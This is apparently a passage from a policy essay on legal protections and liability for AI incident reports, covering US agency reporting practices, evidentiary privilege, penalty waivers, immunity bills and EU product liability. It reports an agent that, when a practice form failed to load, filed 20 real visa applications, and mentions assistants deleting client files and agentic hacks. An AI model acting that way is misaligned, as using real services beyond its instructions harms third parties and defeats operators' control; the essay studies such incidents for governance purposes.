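Federal agencies have meanwhile asked developers to write the kind of documents plaintiffs want. In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for incidents in the training and testing of AI agents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the practices distinguish a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target, from a "control incident", in which an AI agent is the source. In a control incident, the agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and compromises the controls its operator set, whether or not it affects outsiders.

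Anthropic disclosed an event of this kind in October. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications over the summer. Under the practices, a developer should preserve the evidence of such an event, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, trace the root cause and write an after-action report. The practices also create channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the three agencies.

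Hoefer points out that a candid report can be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to another engineer. Voluntary guidance cannot change the rules of evidence, so a developer that follows it carefully may strengthen the case against itself.

Congress has already made another kind of report inadmissible in court. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 directs the government to require power companies, banks and similar businesses to report serious cyberattacks. Plaintiffs cannot obtain these reports in discovery or use them in court. The same protection covers drafts and other records created solely to prepare the reports. Agencies generally may not take enforcement action against a company using information they learned only from its report.

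If Congress copied this rule for AI and the developer of the office assistant reported the deletions, its clients could not use the report. They could still obtain the January test logs and the messages engineers sent on the night of the incident. They could probably also obtain the engineers' analysis of the cause, because the engineers wrote it partly to repair the product. The rule would not protect that analysis, which is the document other developers could learn most from.

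A wider bar would protect that analysis too, but it would be easier to abuse. A developer could attach every damaging document to its report and claim that they were all now inadmissible. It could also conduct its only serious investigation "solely" for the report, leaving clients with raw logs and no explanation. Lawmakers can limit both abuses by protecting only what the developer wrote for the report and requiring it to give injured clients a plain account of the facts.

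GovAI, an AI governance think tank, recommends that reporting systems cover near misses and encourage early, candid reports, according to Hoefer. One way to do that would be to keep only the preliminary report out of evidence. Engineers could then say within three days that they suspected a faulty update, and a jury wouldn't hear about it if they turned out to be wrong. The final report, due perhaps a month later, would remain admissible. The clients would lose little, because a wrong guess is weak evidence of what happened. They would lose more if the first report was right and the final one left out something important, so the rule would need an exception for that.

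The European Union's Product Liability Directive moves in the opposite direction. It will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defects even if they were careful. An injured person who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. A court can also presume a defect when the technology is so complex that proving one would be excessively difficult.

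These rules discourage developers from hiding documents that already exist. They could still encourage developers to write fewer documents, although a developer with no analysis of its own will struggle to rebut a presumption that its product was defective. The Directive also excludes many victims, because only individuals can claim and it does not cover data used for professional purposes. A family whose photographs the assistant had deleted might recover damages, but the forty client firms could not.

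### Advice on regulatory penalties

An agency's promise to waive penalties binds only that agency, so clients can still bring claims against the developer. The developer avoids a fine and the agency learns about a danger, but the public loses a penalty that might have deterred the next failure.

In October 2026, the White House's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. At its meeting on 12 November, members discussed how to encourage providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to come forward about vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*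 (2026). The task force separately discussed national standards for how AI developers should report safety incidents.

Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news post by a company that sells app-building software, gives a more specific account. It reports that the task force advised federal agencies to limit, for 12 months, the regulatory liability of AI companies that voluntarily report critical incidents, because the existing standards for taking action might have a chilling effect. Emergent cites an unnamed administration official and gives the wrong date for the meeting. Reuters, which relied on the administration's statement, mentions neither the 12 months nor any such advice. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) says the talks covered possible approaches and created no new legal protection. The 12-month advice is therefore best treated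 as unconfirmed.

Even if the account is right, private suits are unaffected. A group of presidential advisers can recommend how federal agencies use their powers, but it cannot cancel a claim that a statute or a court has given an injured person, and it has no authority over state attorneys general. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology could continue its case against OpenAI, and so could Texas and California.

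This limits what a waiver can achieve. Suppose a federal agency could fine the developer of the office assistant $3 million. If the developer stays silent, the agency and the clients have a 20% chance of both tracing the $10 million loss to it, so silence costs $2.6 million on average. If it reports publicly, the fine is certain and the clients' chance of winning rises to 90%. Reporting then costs $11 million on average, after subtracting a $1 million gain in reputation. Waiving the fine reduces that to $8 million, still about three times the cost of silence.

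The waiver works much better if the agency also keeps the report confidential. The clients' chance of winning then stays at 20%, so reporting costs $2 million on average, less than staying silent. The agency would learn about the fault, but the forty clients would be no more likely to recover their losses.

Developers could abuse a waiver by confessing only when an investigator is about to find out, or by reporting every trivial event in case one turns out to be illegal. One airline did something similar in the 1970s when it handed its pilots blank forms. An agency can exclude violations that it already knew about or that the developer committed deliberately. A waiver is most useful when no private person has a claim, as with a near miss.

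### Immunity in exchange for published information

Two bills would protect developers from damages if they published safety information. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would protect a developer when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its AI product to serve a client and a product error causes harm. In return, the developer would have to publish and update documents on the model's design, tests and known failures. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. The bill has not become law and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

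Suppose a developer discloses that its chatbot sometimes gets children's doses wrong. A pharmacist later relies on the chatbot and gives a patient a dose that causes $2 million of harm. Under the RISE Act, the patient could sue the pharmacist but not the developer. This might be fair if the pharmacist ignored the warning, since a trained professional was in a good position to catch the mistake. But if the pharmacist checked the dose as carefully as the profession requires, the patient might recover nothing from anyone.

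Illinois's Senate Bill 3444 covers much larger disasters. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), the bill would limit suits over "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer would have to show that it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and that it had published safety and transparency reports. The bill was still pending in April 2026, when OpenAI backed it.

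The threshold could produce strange results. If a faulty model seriously injured 99 people, they could sue under ordinary negligence law, but if it injured one more, all 100 might lose that claim. If the bill's defenders are concerned that negligence damages for a disaster might bankrupt a developer without fully compensating anyone, that is a reason to cap damages or require insurance rather than grant immunity, which leaves the victims with nothing from the developer.

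A developer could try to qualify for either immunity by publishing a hundred pages that list every conceivable failure, including "the system may delete files" on page 60, without disclosing the two deletions its engineers saw in January. To guard against this, lawmakers could require test results, dates and failure rates, and have an outside auditor check them. Clear definitions matter too. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed framework for frontier AI because its liability and whistleblower provisions depended on "severe risk", a term the framework did not define. The Institute added that the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident under the 2022 cyberattack law, four years after Congress passed it.

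### Honest errors and lies

The Sullivan rule protects careless errors but not knowing or reckless falsehoods. The closest equivalent in these measures is SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements by frontier developers about catastrophic risk. The ban does not apply if the developer spoke in good faith and had reasonable grounds at the time.

Suppose a developer announces that its model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, but the claim is false because an engineer read the wrong column of the test results. If two colleagues had checked the figures and also missed the mistake, the exception would probably apply. If nobody had checked them, the statement would be honest but perhaps unreasonable, and a large developer could owe up to $1 million. The actual malice test would protect the developer in both cases. California law gives developers less protection for honest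 mistakes than *Sullivan* gives their critics, though only the attorney general can seek the penalty. The stricter standard is easier to defend when applied to a company that has its own test results to check.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect of an honest but careless error | Effect of a knowing lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: false statements | In force | Penalty possible if the statement was unreasonable | Penalty possible |
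| SB 53 and RAISE Act: exemption from public records laws | California's in force; New York's starts on 1 January 2027 | Report stays exempt | Report stays exempt |
| EU AI Act: incident reports | In force for the most powerful general-purpose models | Fine possible for negligent breaches | Fine possible |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | No protection; liability does not depend on fault | No protection |
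| White House advice on penalties | Unconfirmed | Unknown | Unknown |
| RISE Act | Bill in Congress | Immunity can survive | Immunity lost for wilful misconduct |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Bill, pending in April 2026 | Immunity can survive | Depends on whether a false report meets the publication requirement |

Like the Sullivan rule, both immunity bills protect negligence but not recklessness. But actual malice concerns what a speaker knew about the truth of a statement, whereas immunity under the Illinois bill depends on how the developer caused the harm. A developer could build its model carefully, lie about one test in its safety report, and argue after an unrelated disaster that it had not caused the harm recklessly. A court would then have to decide whether a dishonest report meets the bill's reporting requirement. Lawmakers could settle the question by withdrawing immunity from any developer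 that knowingly or recklessly misstated something important in its published documents.

Confidentiality, by contrast, covers true and false reports alike. An agency that discovers a lie in a confidential report may be able to punish the developer, but outsiders who could have exposed the lie never see the report.

### The dispute over protection

The best argument for legal protection is that engineers cannot learn from incident reports once lawyers have removed the substance. The argument is strongest for near misses and early guesses about causes, where protection does little or no harm to injured people. It is much weaker for immunity from damages, which would encourage candour by denying compensation to people the product has already hurt.

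Attorneys general object for a different reason, which is that they use companies' admissions to decide whom to investigate. California built part of its case against OpenAI on a figure that the company had given the state's investigators. If a state promised never to use such admissions, companies might tell it more, but it would have to prove each case from other evidence, which would be hard when the developer holds most of the logs. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that many experts and policymakers want AI companies to face consequences for hacks by their agents, but that existing law may not provide a clear way to impose them. Adding protections before settling who is liable could leave some victims with no remedy.

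Supporters of strict liability can argue that protection is unnecessary, because a developer that expects to pay damages whether or not it admits a fault has little to lose by admitting it. The argument holds only if clients can trace their losses to the developer without its help. The European directive tries to make this easier by giving injured people access to evidence, which may encourage candour more than strict liability alone.

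In 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation compared three approaches to harm from AI agents. MLex's *Report compares approaches for US AI agent policy* (2025) lists them as a "stick" of lawsuits, a "carrot" of immunity for companies that adopt safety measures, and a "net" of compensation without proof of fault. The net could make it easier to protect candid reports while still compensating victims. If ten developers of office assistants each paid $1 million into a fund, it could repay the forty firms their $10 million whether or not anyone proved negligence, and those firms would lose nothing if the incident report were barred from court. But unless contributions depended on each company's record, careful developers would pay for harm caused by careless ones. If contributions rose after each report, companies would again have a reason to keep quiet.

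OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*. One expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the requirement might also hinder competitors less able to afford the safeguards. OpenAI's support for stricter duties in California is compatible with its support for narrower liability in Illinois, since a large company may find rules easier to plan for than verdicts.

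Congress seems unlikely to offer developers broad immunity soon. On 2 December, House Democrats signalled that they would investigate AI companies and seek new regulations after the summer's hacks, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*).
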